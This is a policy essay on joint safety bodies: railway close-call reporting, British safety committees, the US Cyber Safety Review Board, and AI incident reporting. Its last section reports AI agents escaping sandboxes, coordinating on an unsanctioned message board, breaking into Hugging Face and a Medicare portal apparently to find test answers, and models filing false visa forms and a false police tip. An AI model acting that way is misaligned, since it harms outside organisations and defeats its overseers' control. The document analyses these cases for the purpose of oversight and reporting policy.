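Each participating railway, its unions and the FRA sign an agreement that lists the jobs, places and events the programme covers. The first agreements mainly covered train drivers and conductors. Later ones added dispatchers, mechanics and track workers.

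An employee who sees or causes a close call (a near miss) sends a report to NASA, which also runs the confidential reporting scheme for airlines. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics handled reports for the first three railways. According to NASA's *Report Processing*, an analyst classifies the report, removes personal information and returns an identification strip to the sender as proof of submission. The railway receives only the anonymous version.

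How employees are protected from discipline depends on whether managers already know about the event. If managers don't know, they never learn who reported it, so they can't punish that person. If they do know, or soon will, the employee must tell them promptly as well as reporting to NASA, and the railway then agrees not to discipline the employee. FRA rules normally require the railway to revoke an engineer's certificate for breaking certain operating rules, so the FRA waives that requirement. It also promises not to penalise the railway for the events its workers report.

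Among events that managers know about, the promise excludes any that injured someone or crossed an FRA reporting threshold. The agreements also set a deadline for reporting and state whether one crew member's report protects the rest of the crew. Some limits were odd. For example, New Jersey Transit's workers could report a close call on track their company owned, but not on the Amtrak track that its trains also used.

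Workers sometimes misjudge these limits. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that some employees had reported events they thought were eligible and faced discipline because the events were not. New technology can also change the limits. When railways introduced positive train control, which monitors a train's speed automatically, managers learned of speeding that only the crew would have known about before, so the parties had to revise their agreements.

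### From a report to a corrective action

The anonymous reports go to a peer review team at the railway, made up of union members, managers and FRA inspectors. In one recent freight pilot, each team had seven members: two workers from each of two unions, a manager, a member of the safety department and an inspector. The inspector may not discuss the details of a report outside the team, because the railway would otherwise be giving evidence to its regulator.

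The team worked on damaged switches, for example. A switch is a movable piece of track that sends a train onto one track or another. A train that runs through a switch set for the other track can damage the switch, and the next train may then derail.

The team reads the report and asks why the event happened, then why that cause existed, repeating the question about five times. For example, the conductor may have misread the switch because its marker was hard to see at night. The FRA trains members to consider fatigue, poor communication, pressure to move trains quickly and badly written rules, so that they do not stop at "the conductor was careless". The team then agrees on a corrective action. One pilot site fitted reflective markers that made switch positions easier to see, and another put up posters showing the switches that crews most often ran through.

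A local manager can approve something cheap like a poster, but more expensive changes go to a support team of middle and senior managers. In the pilots, these managers and the peer review teams that wrote the proposals often frustrated each other. The managers complained that proposals didn't show how common a problem was or what the fix would cost. The peer review team members, most of whom ran trains for a living, didn't have the time or training to work this out, and often didn't hear whether managers had accepted their proposals.

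Confidentiality also slows the process. Multer and colleagues found that NASA took 30 to 90 days to process a report. It held each one for at least 30 days to make it harder for managers to guess the sender, and the team might not meet for some time after that. NASA now warns railways about urgent hazards within about five days. Its analysts also phone workers whose reports lack detail, but only 50 to 60 percent respond.

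Implementation tracking has been one of the programme's weakest points. All four pilot sites did little to monitor their corrective actions. Members often arranged a quick fix with a manager they knew and nobody wrote it down, so the knowledge was lost when those members left the team. In March 2024 the FRA released new software that prompts the team to name a responsible person and a due date. A team can mark an action as draft, rejected, on hold, approved, implemented or "no action taken", though "implemented" does not mean that the action worked, as with the NTSB's statuses.

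Multer and colleagues also sorted 232 corrective actions by type. About 44 percent were administrative, such as new procedures or training, and 27 percent were signs, notices and other communications. Another 14 percent concerned workers' behaviour, such as using the right tools. Only 16 percent were engineering changes, which protect people even when they forget a rule. Part-time committees without a budget will probably always choose signs more often than equipment changes.

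### What happened at the four pilot sites

The first four participants were Union Pacific's operations around North Platte, Nebraska; Canadian Pacific's around Chicago; New Jersey Transit; and Amtrak. Ranney and colleagues followed each for about five years, using interviews, surveys and company records. Most of the researchers worked for the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, or its contractors. They were independent of the team that ran the programme, but the FRA paid for the study and an FRA employee was a co-author.

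The railways asked for confidentiality, so the evaluation identifies the sites only by number. Sites 1 and 4 were freight railways and sites 2 and 3 carried passengers.

| Site | Measure | Before, or low use | After, or high use | Change | Comparison area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-error derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9% (not significant) |
| 2 | Derailments from damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | None |
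| 2 | Injuries to train and yard crews, per month | 9.29 | 7.60 | −18% | None |
| 3 | Yard derailments per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% (not significant) | None |
| 3 | Discipline hearings per month | 3.3 | 2.0 | −39% | None |
| 4 | Human-error derailments per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41% (not significant) | −39% |

Site 1 provides the best evidence. Its derailment rate would have reached about 5.3 if it had risen by 9 percent, as the rate at a similar site on the same railway did. The actual rate was 46 percent lower than that. But Site 1 started with more than twice the comparison site's rate, so it may have had more easy improvements to make. Its managers also declined to provide data on derailments with other causes, because they believed C3RS could not have affected those, so the evaluators could not check whether those derailments had fallen just as fast.

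Human-error derailments at Site 4 fell by 41 percent, the same as at Site 1, but they fell by almost as much in the parts of the railway that C3RS did not cover. The evaluators concluded that the programme had no effect at Site 4. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison area, so their improvements might also have happened without the programme.

At Site 2, the evaluators compared periods when workers used the programme heavily with periods of little or no use, including the years before it began. Derailments and injuries both fell during heavy use and returned to their old levels when use dropped. After adjusting for heavier snow in the later years, the fall in derailments was closer to 50 percent. This pattern suggests the programme may have helped, but the numbers are small. Based on the monthly rates, there were about 43 derailments in the low-use months and 25 in the high-use months. The evaluators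 also defined "low use" differently for derailments and injuries, which gave them more than one chance to find an effect.

The workers' explanation makes the result more believable. They said crews at Site 2 used to hide a damaged switch by repairing it themselves, and when they repaired it badly, the next train would derail. Once crews could admit the mistake without punishment, they told a manager, who sent someone qualified to fix the switch. The peer review team was not sure that its corrective actions had helped, because crews kept running through switches. Much of the benefit at Site 2 therefore probably came from the promise not to punish crews rather than from the team's recommendations.

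Better reporting also made the problem look worse. At Site 1, recorded incidents in a category made up mainly of run-through switches rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month after tracking improved. Some people at Site 2 thought poorly of C3RS for the same reason, and staff had to explain that workers were hiding fewer damaged switches, not damaging more.

Site 3 held an estimated 89 fewer discipline hearings than it would have at the old rate, saving about $890,000, which helps to pay for the programme. The fall is weaker evidence of safety, because a promise not to discipline people would reduce hearings even if the railway were no safer. The evaluators had the same problem measuring speeding, the most common subject of reports. The usual measure is the number of engineers who lose their certificates, and C3RS reduces that number automatically.

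The evidence therefore supports an effect on derailments at one site and makes one plausible at another, but there is little or no evidence of an effect at the other two. Even the good results may not apply elsewhere, because the FRA looked for railways that were keen to take part and whose workers and managers already trusted each other enough to negotiate.

### Why the freight railways left

Site 4 received more than three times as many reports per worker as any other site, yet it had the worst results. Workers there distrusted management's motives and came to treat reporting as a "get out of jail free" card, and some cared more about protection than about explaining what had happened. Management introduced a harsher discipline system during the pilot, and one worker lost six months of work over an offence related to his report. Union members left managers to carry out the corrective actions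 alone. The share of surveyed workers willing to report fell from 82 to 62 percent at site 4, while it rose from about half to 83 percent at sites 1 and 2.

Site 4 tried to get fuller accounts by requiring every member of a crew to report before any of them received protection. Local union members agreed, but the national unions did not, and the railway withdrew when its pilot ended. Site 1 left later, despite its success, because it did not trust that the national database NASA was building would conceal the identities of the railway and its workers.

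The conductors' union, SMART-TD, gives a simpler account of Union Pacific's departure. It says the programme was highly successful and the company refused to renew it. Whichever account is right, a voluntary body can lose members even when it reduces accidents.

The two passenger railways stayed, and by 2017 the programme had eight members. All of them carried passengers, and none was a large freight railway.

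### After East Palestine

The derailment at East Palestine in February 2023 put the freight railways under pressure to join the federal close-call reporting system. By early March, all seven of the largest, the Class I railways (now six after a merger), had promised to join, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. Because there were so few companies, the government could quickly get a promise from each, but it had no power to enforce those promises.

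*Railroad giants slam the brakes on safety hotline* (Funk, 2023) reported that by August 2023 the railways had stalled on joining the reporting system over whether they could still discipline some of the workers who reported close calls. Norfolk Southern, whose train had derailed at East Palestine, was the first to join, in January 2024. The US Department of Transportation said the railway's agreement covered engineers and conductors in Atlanta, Elkhart and Roanoke. A year later the engineers' union, BLET, counted three pilot programmes among the large railways, covering "a modest amount of workers", and the unions wrote to all six companies asking them to join fully.

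In August 2025 the FRA dissolved the working group it had formed after the derailment, according to *US rail companies refuse to adopt improved safety policies* (Findijs, 2025), a World Socialist Web Site article that draws on Associated Press reporting. Findijs also writes that none of the companies had taken any real steps to participate, which seems to conflict with Norfolk Southern's pilot. Some smaller freight companies have done more. Belt Railway's *C3RS gaining momentum* reports that the company restarted its programme in late 2023 and that its team reviewed its 100th case about a year later.

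The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a pilot at three terminals of a large, unnamed freight railway. The pilot was due to last only 12 months, though the railway later extended it to about 18. Workers had seen earlier safety initiatives end after a year and were reluctant to trust this one. Many also knew little about it, because the organisers had explained it to crews between jobs over two days, and anyone off work then missed the explanation.

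Each terminal had its own peer review team, whose members knew the tracks well enough to understand reports that lacked detail. But the teams did not share what they learned. One found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it locally. When researchers asked, its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but they had not proposed a wider fix. Spreading such lessons is one of the main reasons to have a joint safety body. The evaluation gives no accident figures, so it does not show whether the pilot reduced harm.

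### Safety committees in British workplaces

The four C3RS pilot sites provide limited evidence. Many British workplaces have joint committees in which managers and workers' representatives discuss safety. Unlike in C3RS, no regulator takes part, but there are enough committees for researchers to compare workplaces with and without one.

The best-known comparison is *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995), which used a 1990 survey to examine how injuries in manufacturing varied with joint committees and union-appointed safety representatives. The Trades Union Congress's *The Union Effect* cites it as evidence that employers with union safety committees had half the injury rate of those that managed safety alone.

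That claim is too strong. Researchers repeated the analysis in 2004, using the original data and then a similar survey from 1998, and the specific results did not hold up. The researchers found adequate support only for the general conclusion that employers should not leave health and safety to management.

One reason for the difficulty is that dangerous workplaces are more likely to have unions. Suppose a foundry would have ten injuries a year without a committee and eight with one, while an office next door has no committee and one injury. The committee has prevented two injuries, but comparing the two workplaces would make it look harmful. Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, found this pattern in the 1998 survey: unions tended to form in accident-prone workplaces and then reduced injuries there. But his data covered a single point in time, so he could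 not track how injuries changed after a union arrived.

Unions may also encourage workers to report injuries they would otherwise have kept to themselves, which raises the recorded rate. This would help explain why studies of unions and injuries often give unclear results and sometimes appear to link unions with danger, as *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (Tasiran, Nichols and Walters, 2007) observes. Site 1's data are better evidence than any of these surveys because they cover several years before and after the change and include a comparison site, though they come from just one place.

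### What workers add and what gets in the way

Workers can tell a safety body about events that leave no record, such as the secretly repaired switches at Site 2, which no manager could have found in a database. Workers can also help carry out recommendations. At the three more successful pilot sites, union members trained colleagues and explained new procedures, and colleagues may be more readily persuaded by them than by a memo from headquarters.

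Their presence also makes it harder for managers to blame every accident on the person nearest to it. Some participants told Multer and colleagues that managers still tried to do this. Managers complained that union representatives cared more about protecting their members than about fixing the hazard. Both complaints are plausible, which is a good reason to include an inspector as well.

Fear of discipline limits what workers will tell the team. At a very small railway, a manager may be able to identify who sent an anonymous report from the time of day and the type of job. Workers who suspect this stay silent or leave out details the team needs to find the cause. The FRA has begun testing peer review teams of people from outside the railway to reduce this problem.

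Bargaining over other matters can also interfere. A contract dispute at Site 2 may have made workers' answers to the final safety survey more negative. Multer and colleagues advise against rewarding union officials or long-serving employees with seats on the team, and recommend choosing people who communicate well and will participate actively. A railway could avoid some of these problems by picking the workers' representatives itself, but those representatives would then owe their seats to the managers they were supposed to check.

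## The US Cyber Safety Review Board: recommendations from a mixed public and private board

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) examined serious computer security failures from 2022 until January 2025. Like the close-call teams on US railways, it brought government and industry together. Those teams include managers who can approve a cheap remedy themselves, whereas the CSRB's private members served as individuals and could not commit their employers to anything. The board was therefore free to criticise a large company severely, but no company had agreed in advance to do what it recommended.

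### An advisory board with borrowed staff

In a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, President Biden directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up the board. Its members had to include officials from the Departments of Defense and Justice, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), along with people from security companies or software suppliers. The secretary chose a chair and a deputy chair, one from government and one from the private sector. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) limited the board to an advisory role.

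The board could not choose its own cases. Only the president, the secretary or the director of CISA could assign it an incident, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). It also had no subpoena power, so companies could refuse its requests for documents and interviews.

All 15 members had other jobs. Under the charter, CISA was to provide five full-time staff, but after the first review the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) complained that it had not had enough support and that members had filled the gaps in their own time.

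The executive order specified that the board's first review should cover the hacking campaign in which attackers got into government agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The campaign had led to a federal emergency response in December 2020. Officials gave the board a different case instead, and it never reviewed the SolarWinds campaign.

### Three reviews

The board's first case was Log4j, a free software component that programmers had built into a huge number of products. In late 2021 researchers discovered flaws in it that could let attackers take over the computers running it. More than 80 companies responded to the board's requests for information, though some organisations refused all or part of them. The review took nearly 136 days instead of the 90 the order allowed.

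The Cyber Safety Review Board called this an "easy" case for cooperation, because the flaw affected thousands of organisations and few of them were under investigation for their part in it. It warned that a company at the centre of an incident might be much less willing to talk, and asked Congress for limited subpoena power.

The Log4j report made 19 recommendations to government and industry, according to the official announcement, which the blogger Dissent (2022) republished. ITPro's *How to protect against 'endemic' Log4j vulnerabilities* describes them as focused on making software more secure and helping organisations respond to flaws. Because the component was so widespread, no single organisation was responsible for fixing the flaw everywhere, and thousands had to find and fix it in their own systems.

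The board's second review, in 2023, examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large technology companies and tried to extort them. The board urged companies to stop relying on login codes sent by text message. It also called on telecoms regulators to act against criminals who trick phone companies into transferring a victim's number.

The third review tested whether a single large company would cooperate. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including that of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reported that Microsoft had cooperated fully by giving briefings and written answers. The board also interviewed Microsoft's main competitors,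 other security companies and government agencies, 20 organisations in all.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Interviewing Microsoft's competitors made this conclusion more persuasive. Amazon, Google and Oracle had each adopted protections that Microsoft lacked, so Microsoft could not easily argue that these were impractical.

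The report made 25 recommendations:

| Addressed to | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft alone | 2 | Publish a plan for security reforms, with specific timelines |
| Cloud companies, alone or with others | 14 | Give customers basic security logs at no extra charge |
| US government agencies alone | 7 | Check each year which protections the major cloud companies use |
| Others | 2 | Examine the security of newly acquired companies |

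None of the 25 recommendations sets a deadline for completion. The board told Microsoft to set its own timelines, and said only that the company's leaders "should consider" putting security work ahead of new features.

### What companies and agencies did next

The clearest effect of the Microsoft review was that Microsoft corrected a public statement, before the board had published any recommendations. In September 2023 Microsoft had announced a likely explanation for the theft of the key. It soon found that it had no evidence the file it blamed had contained the key, and in November it told the board that the statement was inaccurate. But it did not correct the statement until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans. Customers who believed the original explanation may have thought that Microsoft had found and closed the gap, when the company still did not know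 how the hackers had obtained the key.

The effect of the recommendations themselves is harder to judge. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every failing the board had identified. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited Microsoft with a significant effort to replace outdated technology and improve basic security, and pointed to its Secure Future Initiative. Rob Joyce knew the case well because he had served on the board as the NSA's cybersecurity director. But he wrote this in the month the report came out, too early to judge how Microsoft would respond.

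Microsoft had also announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, four months before the board finished. The government had already announced the review by then, so Microsoft may have acted partly because it expected criticism. But customers and Congress were also angry about the intrusion, and Microsoft might have launched the initiative without a board. The effect of the recommendation on free security logs is similarly unclear because, according to the report, Microsoft had recently stopped charging extra for detailed logging.

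Google welcomed the Log4j report within days. Hansen and Venables (2022) wrote in *Google supports CSRB call for open source security improvements* that the company had been glad to take part in the review. The Secretary of Homeland Security promised that his department would help implement the recommendations. These statements are a useful start, but they do not show which recommendations anyone completed.

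The executive order required the secretary to act, as appropriate, on the board's advice about its own organisation. It did not require companies to answer a recommendation, or the board or anyone else to record whether they had followed it. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) would have assigned owners and milestones. It might have turned the recommendation on free logs into a list of cloud companies, with a deadline for each and a yearly count of the customers who had the logs.

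To track implementation, the board asked CISA to check every year which recommended protections the major cloud companies were using and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. This could work without a subpoena, since government customers could see the refusal and buy from another company. But the checks require enough staff, and CISA has since lost about a third of its workforce, according to Democratic lawmakers cited in MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*.

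Even complete tracking would not show whether fewer intrusions succeeded. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion because it had paid for a premium service that included the necessary logs. If every customer had such logs, recorded intrusions could rise while the true number fell, much like the railways' count of damaged switches. The average time between an intrusion and its discovery would be a better measure, though it too would leave out intrusions nobody ever notices.

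### Competitors, customers and missing cases

CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* shows that Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, was the board's usual deputy chair and that another member, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded the security company CrowdStrike. Both companies compete with Microsoft. Adkins was not among the 12 members who took part in the Microsoft review, and Alperovitch, who had left CrowdStrike, served as deputy chair in her place. The board's report on Microsoft does not state whether Adkins recused herself. Another participant worked for Verizon, and the board's next case was the hacking of US telephone companies.

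In 2025 Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked for a review of the board's structure before anyone revived it. He said the board had no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. This was slightly overstated, because the board reported in 2022 that it had adopted procedures on conflicts. But outsiders could not check how well those procedures worked. The board could easily have published each recusal and the reason for it.

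The government members had conflicts too, though these have received less attention. CISA, the FBI and the NSA each had a member on the board during the Microsoft review, and the board also interviewed all three agencies. Many agencies are Microsoft customers. The board criticised Microsoft most harshly and was much milder about the government's security requirements, which it said did not consistently include sound practices for protecting keys. That difference may be fair, since Microsoft lost the key. An independent investigator such as the NTSB could have made the same judgement without evaluating its own members' agencies.

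These conflicts do not undermine the main findings about Microsoft. Microsoft had told the board that its own public explanation was wrong, and three competitors had stronger protections. It would be hard to find people who understand cloud security and have never worked for a cloud company, a security firm or a government agency. Excluding everyone with such a background would probably make a board less biased but also easier to mislead.

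The cases the board did not examine are a more serious weakness. It completed three reviews in almost three years, and none concerned an accidental outage, although the official definition of a significant incident is based on harm and does not require an attacker. The government chose the cases, and its choices meant that the board never publicly reviewed the SolarWinds campaign, which had exposed weaknesses in the government's own agencies. Officials may have had good reasons for preferring Log4j, which was more urgent at the time, but the board had no way to overrule them.

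Defenders of the board mostly argue that having no independent review would be worse. Robert Silvers, its former chair, told Hanson that independent reviews let the wider community learn from an incident and prevent another. Lauren Zabierek, formerly of CISA, pointed out that investigators examine every plane crash thoroughly but software failures have no standing equivalent. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, adds that companies' explanations of their own failures are self-serving, even if accurate. These are strong arguments for some kind of independent review but weaker ones for this board's structure, since a board with full-time members could do the same job.

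### Dismissal in the middle of a review

In January 2025 the board was studying Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking group that had broken into major US telephone companies. On January 20, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary removed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this one. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that he wrote in his memo about ending "the misuse of resources" and focusing on national security. The department told the former members they could reapply, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*.

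A former adviser to two of the department's other committees called the dismissals political in the blog post *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) and predicted that the new committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear. The memo covered every committee, so it is not good evidence that the administration wanted to stop the Salt Typhoon review in particular. But the dismissals did effectively end the review, as four Democratic senators wrote that May, so the telephone companies and their customers never received the board's findings.

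By late November 2026 the department had still not announced any new members. Within six days that month, Microsoft's email service failed for much of a day, the FAA halted departures across the country, and the NSA's classified network went offline. Officials did not link any of these failures to hackers. Microsoft wrote its own account of its failure, and the FAA is investigating its own with L3Harris, a contractor that had been installing equipment at one of the sites involved. No federal agency has published a study covering all three failures. Hanson notes that the old board might not have examined them either.

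### What a law could and could not fix

Two bills would create a successor, and both also cover incidents involving AI. They differ mainly in how independent the new board would be.

Senator Ed Markey's bill, introduced in September 2026, would create an independent board of five members. The president would appoint them, subject to Senate confirmation, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board could issue subpoenas, would have to publish its findings, and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

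Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in November. It would place the new board inside CISA, with rules on conflicts of interest and no power to regulate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the members would decide by majority vote whether to open an investigation and would have to publish their criteria for choosing cases. This would address Garbarino's complaint and make it harder for officials to steer the board away from an embarrassing incident. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

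A statute would stop a secretary from abolishing the board with a memo and could give it its own budget, but it would not guarantee that the board had members. Congress created CISA by law, yet the agency has had no confirmed director since January 2025. Markey's board would be more independent than one inside CISA, but it could be left without members, like the old one, if the president and the Senate could not agree on whom to appoint.

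CAST has survived since the 1990s on a charter and voluntary agreements, so a joint safety body can last without subpoenas or a law like Markey's. Airlines, manufacturers and unions choose their own representatives on CAST, and a new administration cannot dismiss them. The Secretary of Homeland Security controlled every seat on the CSRB, and the companies its members came from had no stake in whether the board continued.

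Subpoena power would also do nothing to get recommendations carried out. Congress could separately require cloud companies to respond publicly to recommendations within 90 days, as the Secretary of Transportation must respond to the NTSB. Microsoft and its competitors could still reject recommendations, but their customers would know when they did.

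## AI incident data: what the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 showed

The Cyber Safety Review Board had been without members for a year and a half when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. No public body was ready to investigate, so Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated, along with three outside researchers to whom OpenAI gave access. Their accounts show how much data an AI company can produce about an incident and how much of that data it can withhold.

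### Warnings, breach and disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, could find and exploit security flaws. The tests ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents away from outside systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. It attributes most of this to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

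In May, before the breach, agents used a piece of shared internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage, according to OpenAI's later technical report. The company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face's investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents were active inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half of those days. The investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

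Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, told law enforcement and disclosed the breach on 16 July, but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI came forward on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Unlike the wreckage of an aircraft, which usually has the operator's name painted on it, an AI agent carries no mark showing who runs it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have gone on looking for a criminal.

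The disclosure led other developers to examine their own records, where they quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). This is some of the best evidence that AI companies can learn from one another's failures, but it also shows that these incidents had gone unnoticed until another company's disclosure prompted a search.

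### Who investigated, and who checks the fixes

OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and published its report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gave a second account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

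About 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that summarised the findings. Outsiders would probably never have learned this without OpenAI's cooperation. But the researchers covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warning in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, which are questions an NTSB investigator would have considered central.

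METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. It also wants them to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests narrower early inquiries to get the basic facts out sooner.

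OpenAI's own remedies included more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Soon afterwards, on 20 September, another agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot, according to a complaint by California's attorney general. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that account is accurate, the monitoring worked but the automatic shutdown failed, and simply marking the remedies "implemented" would hide that difference.

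No outside body had a standing duty to check OpenAI's remedies, though some may now do part of that work. The EU's AI Office has opened an investigation, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November, asking for an injunction. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that OpenAI and the other signers of a White House accord have also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

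### Laws that missed the breach

Several laws require frontier developers to report incidents. The table follows Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, and Mission Local.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services, for the 15-day reports |
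| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds firmer deadlines for the developers that sign it, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

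On 10 August a California official told a state hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. According to Mission Local, the law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as injury, death or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation and injured nobody. At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A state that receives no reports cannot tell whether companies had no incidents, had only incidents below the threshold, or ignored the law.

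New York and Illinois will require faster reporting of the same narrow class of events. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition, so a safety body that relied on these laws for its data might have received none.

The shorter deadline would matter more if lawmakers also required reports of near misses. OpenAI might then have had to report the events of May well before the breach, even under a 15-day deadline. But for the outage in early July, a 15-day deadline would have passed after the agents had left Hugging Face, while a 72-hour deadline would probably have passed before they got in. Even then, the report could have helped prevent the breach only if someone had read it and been able to act.

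It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that the definition includes cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient and began its investigation. California's emergency office could not have done as much about a breach below its threshold.

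Deadlines also have a weakness that an Australian case exposed. On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old runs, and on 10 September it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

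OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the Australian government. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a similar law would have shortened only the second delay. A developer can search its records slowly and still meet every such deadline. The Australian government was responsible for the remaining nine days, most of which might have been prevented by a single official address for such reports. Australia has since agreed to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

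Such delays are common. Manifold Security, an AI security vendor, has compiled 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. This figure excludes undisclosed incidents, so the true median could be longer.

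### Washington's demand and its voluntary practices

The federal government became more active in October, after Anthropic disclosed several incidents of its own. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When it failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. A model also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

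The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It said that this was not optional and that it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The task force named no penalties, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it had not explained how it would monitor compliance. No federal law clearly requires these reports, so companies mainly have to weigh the consequences of angering the White House.

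At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. At a meeting on 12 November, he was still describing progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Their most useful contribution may be two definitions, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or ability to oversee the agent. A control near miss does not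 reach that point but presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

These definitions require neither injury nor harm to an outsider. The Hugging Face breach fits them easily, and OpenAI's agents might already have met one of them in May. They exclude actions an agent takes because an attacker fed it malicious instructions. This exclusion makes sense for studying why models misbehave on their own, but a company whose files an agent has deleted will want to know about both kinds of failure.

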